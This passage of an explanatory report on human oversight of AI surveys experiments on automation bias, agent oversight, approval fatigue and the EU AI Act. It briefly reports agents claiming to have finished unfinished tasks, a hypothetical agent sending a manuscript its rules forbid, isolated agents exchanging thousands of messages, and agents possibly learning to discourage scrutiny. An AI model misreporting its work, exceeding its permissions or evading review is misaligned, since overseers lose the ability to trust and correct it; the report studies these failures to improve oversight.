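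They therefore rejected 45 per cent of the recommendations from either system. If we treat advice from the biased system as the signal, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and d′ is zero. This is a crude measure, because a biased system can also recommend the right candidate. But it shows that participants often disagreed with the AI without reducing the influence of its bias. An inspector who looked only at how often they overrode the system might have concluded that oversight was working.

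EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the research, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, which the overseers did not do. It did not reduce bias about nationality, so better design was also only a partial remedy.

The experiment is evidence against relying on the person who handles each application to find a pattern of discrimination on their own. It does not prove that people can't recognise unfairness, because an overseer who saw figures for men and women side by side would have had an easier task.

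Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to correct it if they believed an AI system, rather than a person, had given it. The error was the same in both cases, so the difference was in the teachers' willingness to intervene.

### When the AI is better than the overseer

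A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people working with AI to each working alone. Recchia and colleagues report that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together hurt performance most in decision-making and improved it in creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

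AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the second situation has become more common. The meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023, which is a reason not to assume its average always holds. Still, later work has found the same problem with reliable systems. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal results. People generally do better with such a system than without it, but not as well as the system alone. The article reports this pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and the detection of fake reviews.

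People who compare two photographs of faces make errors in 10 to 20 per cent of cases even in good conditions, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that this includes people who do it for a living. Suppose a border officer is wrong about 10 per cent of pairs and the software about 2 per cent. If the officer's opinion always prevailed, 10 per cent of the decisions would be wrong, however accurate the software was. The officer can improve on the software's accuracy only by knowing when to accept its answer instead of their own.

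In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the average participant failed to correct the software's rare errors and overturned some of its correct decisions, and so was less accurate than the software alone.

People also don't necessarily learn to use a better system well. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people's use of a diagnostic aid with the best possible strategy. The more useful the aid was, the further they fell short of the best results possible with it.

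Recchia and colleagues also found a reason to doubt a hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Participants may have used a simple rule, answering from their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer when they did not. On factual questions, those who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. The rule works only when people know things that the model doesn't, which is less common with newer models.

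For oversight, whether the person has information the AI lacks matters more than the average accuracy of either. A radiologist who is less accurate than a CT tool can still catch its errors if they know something the tool does not, such as that the patient had brain surgery last month. A radiologist who sees only what the tool sees, and reads it less well, has little to add.

### The Swedish mammography trial

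The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a breast cancer screening programme in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

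Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The medical news service ecancer (2026) reported that interim results had also shown a 44 per cent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

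This trial is far stronger evidence about medical practice than a laboratory study with simulated advice. It shows that AI can improve a real screening service in which radiologists still make the decisions. But it tests joint decision-making, not oversight. It compared radiologists with and without AI and had no group in which the software decided alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists raised, lowered or did not change the software's accuracy. Many of the extra cancers may have been found because the software corrected human errors by flagging cancers that a radiologist would otherwise have missed.

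The trial did not measure error detection or synergy, the two more demanding levels of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe. A trial of oversight would have to count how often radiologists corrected the software and how often they wrongly overruled it, or compare their results with those of the software alone.

The Swedish arrangement suggests where an organisation should use its people. The software directed a second radiologist to the highest-risk cases, and at least one radiologist still read every image, so nobody had to spend a shift waiting for a rare alarm.

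### Automation bias, vigilance and rare errors

Automation bias is the usual explanation when people accept a machine's errors. It can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* calls omission and commission errors. A radiologist makes an omission error if they overlook a bleed because the tool did not mark it, and a commission error if they treat a harmless calcification as a bleed because the tool marked it.

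The Monash experiment is good evidence of this bias because it varied only what the teachers believed about the source of the grade. The heart-sound experiment is less clear evidence because physicians might have deferred just as much to a human colleague who they had heard was right 96 per cent of the time.

Deferring to the tool is sometimes the right choice. The best policy for the radiologist with a d′ of 2.17 leaves 152 of the tool's 200 errors uncorrected, because most of the results that look slightly suspicious are right. An investigator who looked at one of these 152 scans after an accident might conclude that the doctor trusted the tool too much, even though the doctor had followed the best available policy. To show bias, the investigator would have to show that the doctor also deferred when the evidence of an error was strong.

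People also make the opposite mistake of overruling reliable systems. In-Mind's article suggests that they do this because they want to contribute something, underestimate how good the system is, and trust people's judgement more than a machine's. This last claim seems to conflict with the Monash result, but the two may apply to different situations. The teachers had to challenge an existing decision, whereas people who receive advice can simply prefer their own opinion. Whatever the explanation, telling overseers to trust the AI less, or more, will correct one mistake but risk causing the other.

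The loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described is a separate problem, because a bored overseer may not notice the evidence at all. Most of the experiments on AI barely test this, because they are short and keep participants busy throughout. Working through forty heart sounds, for example, doesn't show whether someone would stay alert during a month of night shifts in a control room.

The experiments also contain far more errors than a good system produces. The coding agent's first attempt was defective in four of every six tasks, while the CT tool is wrong once in 50 scans. Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative evidence that people catch fewer errors when errors are less frequent. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people faced the 11 later defects, so the drop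 may be partly due to chance. But if people check less carefully after one correct result, they may also do so after 49 in a row.

### Which remedies have evidence

The AI Act tries to counter automation bias partly by requiring providers to enable overseers to be aware of it, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who learned the AI could be wrong were less likely to adopt its systematic errors. A general message worked as well as an error percentage. But in a further experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people without the AI.

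Feedback looks more promising. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three programs had turned out before they began the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since there was no group without feedback. Their confidence hardly changed, so they improved at oversight but not at judging their own performance. A hospital could try this by inserting scans with known errors into radiologists' work and telling them afterwards which errors they missed.

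The evidence for several popular remedies is weaker:

- Cognitive forcing failed in the heart-sound experiment, although Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.
- Explanations of the AI's output do not guarantee that people understand it or intervene reliably, according to Gaube and colleagues.
- Training and confidence scores have helped in some studies but not consistently, as Sterz and colleagues found in their review of the literature.

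Sterz and colleagues also describe a method that changes the overseer's task. For each case, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system decides by itself. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set were more accurate than people with a free choice. The restriction prevents some human errors, but it also reduces oversight, because nobody checks the single-answer cases and people cannot correct the system when the right answer is not in the set.

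Remedies aimed at individual overseers do not solve the problem of the 42 physicians who did not report that the system was failing. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions with tools that track results across many patients. Physicians can then concentrate on individual cases.

### What the experiments mean for the definition

The physicians who accepted wrong advice may still have been overseeing the AI, because an experiment that counts errors measures only how effective the oversight was. Participants caught over half of the errors in one experiment and 39 per cent in another. A low rate of detection does not show that oversight, as defined, is impossible.

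The hit rate alone is a poor measure of success, as the CT example shows. Schlicker and colleagues propose two better standards. Oversight could count as successful if people with AI do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as people without it. The physicians failed to meet the first standard while the system was reliable and the second once it had begun to fail. The Swedish radiologists met the second, and nobody tested the first. A hospital should choose the standard based on what it would do instead of having doctors oversee the tool. If it would let the tool report scans by itself, it should use the first standard. If its doctors would read the scans unaided, it should use the second.

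Most of the figures depend on the experimental set-up. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another. In most of these experiments, participants had to give an answer in every case, as a human in the loop does. A senior radiologist on the loop can leave a result alone, which may lead to fewer unnecessary reversals but more missed errors. Experiments that require an answer every time cannot measure the balance between these two effects.

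Poor set-ups do not explain every failure. The EDPS writes that human involvement often fails to prevent harm because organisations implement it badly or give people too little control over the system. But the physicians could reject any recommendation, and the programmers could change any line of code. Of the four conditions for an effective overseer, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access, so a stop button would not have helped them.

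If oversight has to aim at sufficient mitigation, such evidence can eventually affect whether an arrangement counts as oversight. A hospital that has never tested its radiologists can sincerely have that aim. If it tests them, finds that they wrongly change more results than they correct with no gain in safety, and changes nothing, it becomes hard to say that its reviews still have that aim. Green recommends that the organisation run such tests before it adopts the system. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) describes a study whose researchers recommend testing people and algorithms together, with the technology performing well, moderately and badly. For the CT tool, that means giving radiologists a set of results with known errors, some rare and some subtle, and counting both the errors they catch and the correct results they reverse.

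## Whether AI agents leave room for oversight at runtime

A radiologist who checks the CT tool judges one result at a time and can correct it before anyone acts on it. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions a day, many of which take effect immediately. Baum and colleagues give the example of a "secretary agent" that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining unimportant requests and referring the rest to her.

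### The dilemma

The group leader could approve every action. If the agent handles 30 items an hour over an eight-hour day and she needs a minute to check each one, she would spend four hours a day on approvals and might as well answer much of the mail herself. She could instead review the agent's actions every Friday. This saves time, but if the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person on Monday, she can't get it back on Friday. Baum and colleagues conclude that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing actions afterward comes too late to prevent some harms.

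A middle course is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. These may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls (single actions such as running a program or querying a database) and classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. At that rate, the group leader would have about two actions to approve a day. But nearly half of those tool calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so most of what a secretary agent sends would count as irreversible.

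Selective approval also misses harms that build up from individually harmless actions. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, a group leader's agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students one of her main duties, but no single refusal would have alerted her to the problem.

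Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but still drive too fast for an owner whose priority is arriving safely. A person who approves actions one by one mostly checks them against proximal reasons. Distal reasons can guide the whole series of actions only if they are in place before the agent starts.

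### Anticipatory oversight

Their solution, anticipatory oversight, moves most of the person's work to before and after the agent acts. It relies on planning, teaching and learning, the three functions in Sheridan's cycle that the Dagstuhl definition leaves out. Managers who delegate work do much the same, but they can count on shared training and conversation. A human secretary at a university probably knows that students matter, and can ask if unsure. The group leader can't assume this of an agent, so she has to write her reasons down. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda and describe four kinds of content:

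- Purposes: what the agent should achieve, and which aims come first when they conflict. For example, it should answer routine mail and protect her research time.
- Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do. It may decline meetings but not agree to contracts.
- Considerations: values and duties that guide it where the rules don't settle a case, such as confidentiality.
- Escalation triggers: conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her, such as a legal threat or a high degree of uncertainty.

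There also has to be a way to make the agent follow the agenda. Training can make it responsive to the reasons in the agenda. Developers can build limits into its decision process, such as a component that blocks forbidden actions. Software outside the agent can restrict its access to files and networks, or raise an alarm.

### The secretary agent through one cycle

Suppose that in the specification phase, the group leader's first agenda instructs the agent to protect her research time, keep existing appointments and send papers to fellow researchers who ask for them, but doesn't mention students.

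In the action phase, the agent works for a week without her approval. It declines 14 of 20 meeting requests from students but only 6 of 30 from journalists and collaborators, who ask further ahead. It also sends an unpublished manuscript to six researchers, who each had a plausible reason to want it.

On Friday, she reviews the week's actions together and sees that the agent refused 70 per cent of the students but only 20 per cent of the others. She realises that she had taken it for granted that supervision comes first, and that she wants stricter confidentiality than she had written down. She therefore reserves two hours a week for students, tells the agent to alert her before it declines a third student in one week, and forbids it to send unpublished work without her approval.

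The following Wednesday, the agent is about to decline a third student, so it alerts her and she moves another appointment. This is ordinary real-time intervention, arranged in advance through the agenda. Baum and colleagues therefore regard anticipatory and reactive oversight as complements.

The new rule does nothing about the six copies of the manuscript, and inspection caught that harm no earlier than a weekly review would have. Anticipatory oversight can prevent harms a person foresees and repeats of harms she discovers, but not the first occurrence of a harm she didn't foresee. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated cases before the agent handles real mail, and inspecting at several intervals, from single sessions to long-term reviews. Both measures would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

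The failure in this example was in the specification. Baum and colleagues distinguish it from three others:

| Failure | Example | Who mainly has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention students | The group leader |
| Translation | The system turns her reasons into a single priority score and loses the exceptions | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent sends a manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
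| Inspection | She doesn't read the record of the week's actions | The group leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

They also hold that the group leader owes an explanation to those affected, such as the students, even if she did everything right and could not have foreseen the harm. Having had the opportunity to take precautions is enough to make her answerable, though not blameworthy. Answerability in this sense is weaker than the moral responsibility in Sterz and colleagues' formula, which requires sufficient knowledge of the situation.

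### Three demands on the system

The cycle works only if the system has three properties, which Baum and colleagues call articulability, inspectability and modifiability.

Articulability means that the group leader can express her agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions. She may want the agent to decline unsolicited media requests unless the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. A system that accepts only a fixed list of rules would force her to foresee every exception. A system that reduces her reasons to a hidden score would also fail, even if it usually made the right choice.

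Inspectability means that the person overseeing the agent can compare what it did with the agenda. The system has to record enough about each action to show how the action relates to her reasons, and it has to let her see patterns across many actions. The records also have to be readable, because even correct justifications are useless if there are too many for a person to get through.

Modifiability means that an overseer's changes reach the agent reliably, in time, and at the level of individual considerations. If she inspects the agent weekly but the provider needs a month to update it, she will find the same fault several weeks in a row. A system that had to be retrained for every change would not meet this requirement.

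Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents fully meet these demands. They cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An overseer who relied on such reports would have a false record of what the agents did. Baum and colleagues recommend postponing the use of high-risk agents that can't meet the demands.

### Whether setting rules in advance happens at runtime

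Baum and colleagues call all this a runtime practice, although the group leader does much of it while the agent isn't acting. They argue that an agent's runtime has phases. Each assignment begins with instructions, continues with the agent's actions and ends with a result that someone can examine. These phases resemble a product's life cycle, but they all occur after the product has entered service. The group leader also sets rules for a particular deployment and revises them in response to what the agent does, as Baum and Laux require of anticipatory correction.

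The case against counting the specification phase as part of runtime is that rules set in advance look like design. In the first week, the group leader has configured a product and nobody is watching it, so her agenda resembles a limit that a hospital sets once for its CT tool. Calling this phase runtime doesn't give her any more power over the message the agent is sending now.

The claim is right about some parts of the practice and doubtful about others. Escalation triggers fit even a strict runtime definition, because they let a person step in while the agent is working. Inspection and revision are delayed forms of monitoring and intervention, which fit if runtime means the whole period after release. Writing the first agenda is neither monitoring nor intervention, and is better described as something that enables oversight. The claim is therefore strongest for an agent that works for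 months under regular review and weakest for one that books a single trip, because the user of that agent never reaches a second cycle.

### The illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces agendas, inspection records and histories of revisions. Critics could object that these documents create an appearance of control whether or not anyone exercises it. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach does not prevent this illusion, but reply that three of its features make the illusion easier to recognise. First, an agenda written only for compliance is a flat list, without the reasons and exceptions that a genuine one contains. Second, a ritual inspection files the logs without examining the agent's actions as a whole. Third, the person in charge remains answerable for harm even if the paperwork is complete.

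The reply is of limited help to an outside inspector, because a consultant could write a thoughtful agenda that the company then ignores, and answerability matters mainly after someone has been harmed. Better evidence would be a case where an inspector found a problem, the company changed the agenda and the agent then behaved differently. The inspector could also ask the agent to do something the agenda forbids and see how it responds.

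Baum and colleagues admit that their approach takes regular time and attention, and that a person without support will fail at it no matter how good the system is. Whether people will make that effort is an empirical question, and there is some evidence on what they do now.

### How developers oversee software agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They held the interviews, which lasted about an hour each, in July and August 2025. Instead of supplying a definition of oversight, they asked the developers what it meant to them and what they did before, during and after the agent's work. They found four kinds of oversight work:

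| Kind of work | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Set permissions, list forbidden actions and write standing instructions | They know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control |
| Co-planning | Draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into small parts | They can't tell in advance how much detail it needs |
| Real-time monitoring | Watch its actions or written reasoning, and pause or stop it | A redirected agent may not get back on track, so they start again |
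| Post hoc review | Read the changed code and run tests | They didn't write the code, and have to review it again after every fix |

The developers talked most about reviewing the agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave the agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check once done. Some developers put a lot of work into setting up the agent, while others accepted the default settings.

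To save time when reviewing, the developers also relied on rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code passing its tests was correct, that a quick look would reveal problems, and that they could trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, but the shortcuts can still fail, as with the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

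The study supports Baum and colleagues' view that much of the work happens before and after the agent acts. It doesn't show that this work is effective, because it records what developers said they did, not how many errors they caught. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and all 17 worked with software. Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that their findings don't justify redefining oversight to include good engineering practice.

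### How often people approve and interrupt

Usage data cover many more people but show less about what they were thinking. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

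Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users may interrupt for reasons other than reducing risk. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of cases), and in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also don't show whether users were watching during the 91 per cent of turns they didn't interrupt.

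Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks its customers carried out elsewhere.

Users can also approve requests with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17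 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with people no longer reading repetitive requests.

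Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those the agent presented for approval. They may often have done so because they preferred another method, not because they saw a danger. But the contrast suggests that reviewing one plan is a better use of a person's attention than reviewing a hundred small permission requests, provided that the agent then keeps to the plan.

Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It allows or blocks actions, and the session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The check is an automated filter, not human oversight, but the return to manual approval is an escalation trigger of the kind Baum and colleagues describe. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions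 themselves.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents need to be checked while they work, but that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers can't test every possible sequence of actions beforehand, and a review of the final output may miss a harmful step or come too late to undo it. But a user who oversees an agent as it works has to simultaneously pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of information and judge each request. After many requests, they stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Over a longer period, they also lose the skills they need to judge the work, as Bainbridge's control-room operators did.

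The paper adds that training could make this worse. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, agents may learn to produce easy summaries that discourage scrutiny. The paper doesn't report a measured case of this.

Its remedies include:

- letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, so that the user can review related actions together
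- requiring explicit checks only before consequential steps
- planting known errors to test whether overseers are still alert
- giving overseers breaks, rotating their tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI
- making sure that the overseer doesn't benefit from approving the output.

The paper responds to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that agents act, whereas search engines only return results for a person to evaluate. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that they would help, but points out that users rarely study them closely and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift. The third is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has shown this, and that developers who train models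 on the ratings of inattentive people may reinforce the problem.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, but the experiment didn't measure whether they lost any skill. Much of the research the paper cites on declining skills concerns other kinds of automation or AI, such as chatbots that help people write essays.

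Large numbers of agents also make oversight at runtime harder. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Even afterwards, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so people probably could not have followed it all as it happened.

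### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and many agents aren't high-risk. The Act doesn't mention agents, but Nannini and colleagues explain that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. They class an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent, because the classification depends on what the agent does. The secretary agent would probably escape Article 14 too, unless the group leader let it rank applicants for a job. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents therefore comes from uses that Article 14 doesn't cover.

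Suppose a company uses an agent to rank applicants, arrange interviews and send rejections. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 assumes people can understand the agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, and that this kind of control is difficult to establish in such a case. An emergency shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. If a recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 200 of 300 rejections, a rollback can't restore the earlier state, because 200 applicants have already been told.

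Gardhouse and colleagues also find the deployer's duties too limited. In their view, the duties to assign competent people and follow the provider's instructions don't clearly require the deployer to set up complex oversight mechanisms.

Baum and colleagues think that anticipatory oversight can satisfy Article 14, and they match their three demands to the abilities the article requires of overseers. Inspectability would help overseers understand the system and notice anomalies. Articulability would help them interpret its output, and modifiability, together with external limits and alarms, would help them override or stop it. The first match is convincing. The second is weaker, because telling an agent what matters is different from interpreting what it produces. The third depends almost entirely on the external limits and alarms, since a revised agenda can't stop an action already under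 way.

The article leaves some room for their approach because it adapts oversight to the system and doesn't require a person to watch every step. Baum and colleagues accept that only a case-by-case assessment can show whether a particular agent complies.

Writing a detailed agenda might also give the company the legal duties of a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on those duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, companies would have a reason to give their agents fewer instructions, which would make oversight worse.

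Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour changes during use and nobody can trace the changes. They also report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

These writers disagree more about what should change than about today's agents. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change their approach because the Act was designed for conventional systems. Baum and colleagues would keep the requirement for effective oversight and postpone the use of high-risk agents that can't meet it. This second position fits the Act's current wording better, since Article 14 makes no exception for systems that are hard to oversee.

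A company can sometimes redesign the work instead of giving up the agent. The recruitment agent could prepare all 300 rejections and hold them for a day. A recruiter could then compare rejection rates across groups, read a sample and stop the whole batch before any applicant received an email.

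## Whether reducing risk is the purpose, and how much is enough

A recruiter who reviews 300 rejections before they go out may stop some wrong ones. Applicants the agent rightly rejected gain nothing from this check, yet many would still want a person to have considered their application. The Dagstuhl definition doesn't cover that wish, because it makes reducing risk the aim of oversight. Some legal scholars and philosophers think automated decisions need human involvement for reasons besides reducing risk.

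### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who want a human in an automated process should first be clear about why. The paper distinguishes nine roles for the human, and one person can fill several at once. The table applies seven of them to a caseworker who reviews an AI tool's decisions on disability benefits.

| Role | What the caseworker does | Could it matter if the tool never made a mistake? |
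|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes factual errors, adapts the decision to an unusual case, counteracts bias | No |
| Resilience | Takes over if the tool breaks down | Only as insurance |
| Friction | Slows the process, so that the tool can't refuse thousands of people overnight | Only as insurance |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Yes |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person and not as a data record | Yes |
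| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Yes |
| Interface | Helps the claimant deal with the system | Yes |

The first three roles reduce risk, and the other four mostly serve other purposes. An agency has to know which roles it wants people to fill, because different roles call for different arrangements. To correct errors, a caseworker needs the file and enough time to read it, but to protect the claimant's dignity, the caseworker probably has to speak to the claimant, even if the conversation adds nothing to the file.

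### A benefits tool that is always right

Suppose the tool decides 20,000 claims a year and refuses 4,000 of them. A caseworker has a day to reverse each refusal before the letter goes out. The caseworker spends 15 minutes on each refusal, which adds up to 1,000 hours a year, and reverses none in the first year.

This record doesn't prove that the tool is accurate, since a caseworker who never opened a file would have the same record. Even if the caseworker would have caught every mistake, a year without mistakes leaves some doubt. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* cases, its rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). For 4,000 cases a year, that is about three wrongful refusals a year. The tool could also go wrong after an update. These are all reasons to keep the review, and they all concern risk.

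To see whether the review has any purpose besides reducing risk, we can assume the agency knows that every refusal is right and always will be. On the risk view, the review is then pointless. It may even do harm, because it delays each letter by a day and takes 1,000 hours that the agency could use to help people who never applied because they couldn't understand the form.

On the dignity view, the agency may still owe claimants a person's attention before it refuses them an income. On the accountability view, someone has to take responsibility for the refusal and explain it, which software can't do. Both views are plausible, but neither supports the agency's current review, because the claimant gets the same letter whether or not anyone spent 15 minutes on the file. A phone call would do more for the claimant's dignity, and a named official who can explain the decision would do more for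 accountability.

The agency owes claimants something close to oversight. The official who calls a claimant needs the power to reverse the refusal, even if they never have cause to use it. Without that power, the call would be a courtesy at best, and some claimants would find it insulting. An official who examines the case, listens to the claimant and can change the result does nearly everything an overseer does under the Dagstuhl definition, and differs only in aim.

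### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed another standard in 2018, for what they and others call meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A soldier using such a weapon might approve targets without really understanding why the machine chose them. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the literature has come to regard "mere" control as insufficient because people now have to supervise systems that work much faster and at a much larger scale than humans can.

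Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which Crick (2026) summarises in *Human rights in the loop*:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons.
- Tracing: its behaviour remains traceable to people who can understand their role and bear responsibility for the consequences.

Neither condition concerns how often the system is wrong, so a low-risk system can fail both. Suppose the law grants a benefit to people who are too ill to work, but the tool has learned to decide by how often claimants collect prescriptions. Even if it has been right every time so far, it fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the law's reason for granting the benefit. An inspector could show this by changing one fact in a test file, so that a doctor certifies that the claimant has recovered but the prescriptions continue. If the tool still grants the benefit because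 of the prescriptions, it isn't responding to whether the claimant is too ill to work.

The tool fails the tracing condition if its developer has gone out of business, the staff know only how to start it, and the manager who bought it never learned how it works. Nobody can then answer for its decisions, even if every one is correct. Conversely, an experimental surgical robot could respond to the surgeon's reasons, and the surgeon could understand it and accept responsibility, while the operation remained very dangerous.

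Defenders of the risk view have a good argument that tracking reduces future risk, because a tool that is right for the wrong reason will probably fail when circumstances change, for instance when pharmacies start to deliver by post. Their argument is weaker for tracing. People who know they are responsible may take more care, but finding someone to answer for a decision does not make it more accurate.

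The two conditions make a poor definition of oversight, though, because neither requires anyone to watch the system while it runs. Designers and managers could satisfy both before the first claim arrives. Tracking also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A minister who wants to cut spending and a legislator who wanted to support ill people would expect different things from the same tool.

### Whether other aims compete with reducing risk

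Sterz and colleagues call risk mitigation the main objective of oversight and concentrate on it, but they accept that others could focus instead on accuracy, trust, autonomy, accountability or liability. They see no inherent conflict, at first sight, between these aims and their account. They also assume that oversight should make things better in some respect rather than be an end in itself.

This reply works in most cases. An agency that gives its caseworkers enough power, knowledge and control over their own actions to reduce risk also has people who can answer for its decisions. But they have to be the right people. Fink's worry about liability applies to an agency that names a caseworker only to have someone to blame.

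Aims that are compatible in principle can still compete for time. In 15 minutes, a caseworker can read the file or talk to the claimant, but probably not both. If the tool often makes mistakes, the caseworker should read the file, because a kind conversation doesn't make up for a wrongful refusal. If the tool is always right, reducing risk is no reason to do either, and the agency has to decide based on the aims that Sterz and colleagues set aside.

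A bolder reply is to count indignity as a harm. Lauber-Rönsberg told the Dagstuhl seminar that oversight under the AI Act aims to mitigate risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If claimants have a right to human consideration, an agency that denies it to all of them is certain to cause harm. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly includes damage to the right to an effective remedy among "human rights risks" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

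That reply defends the risk view but leaves it with little content, since we can restate any aim as reducing the risk of failing to achieve it. The usual measurements would also miss some of what the reply counts as risk. An experiment that counts wrong decisions would find no risk in the benefits agency, however badly the agency treated its claimants.

### Whether failed oversight is still oversight

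If the tool does make mistakes and the reviews catch none of them, whether the agency has had human oversight depends on the definition. The Dagstuhl working group requires an activity and treats its effectiveness as a separate question. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* requires a capacity. Few writers define oversight as requiring success, but people come close to doing so when they conclude from an accident that there was no oversight.

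| Caseworker | Definition by activity | Definition by capacity | Definition by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every refusal without opening the file, despite having the training, time and authority to do more | Not oversight, because nobody is monitoring | Oversight | Not oversight |
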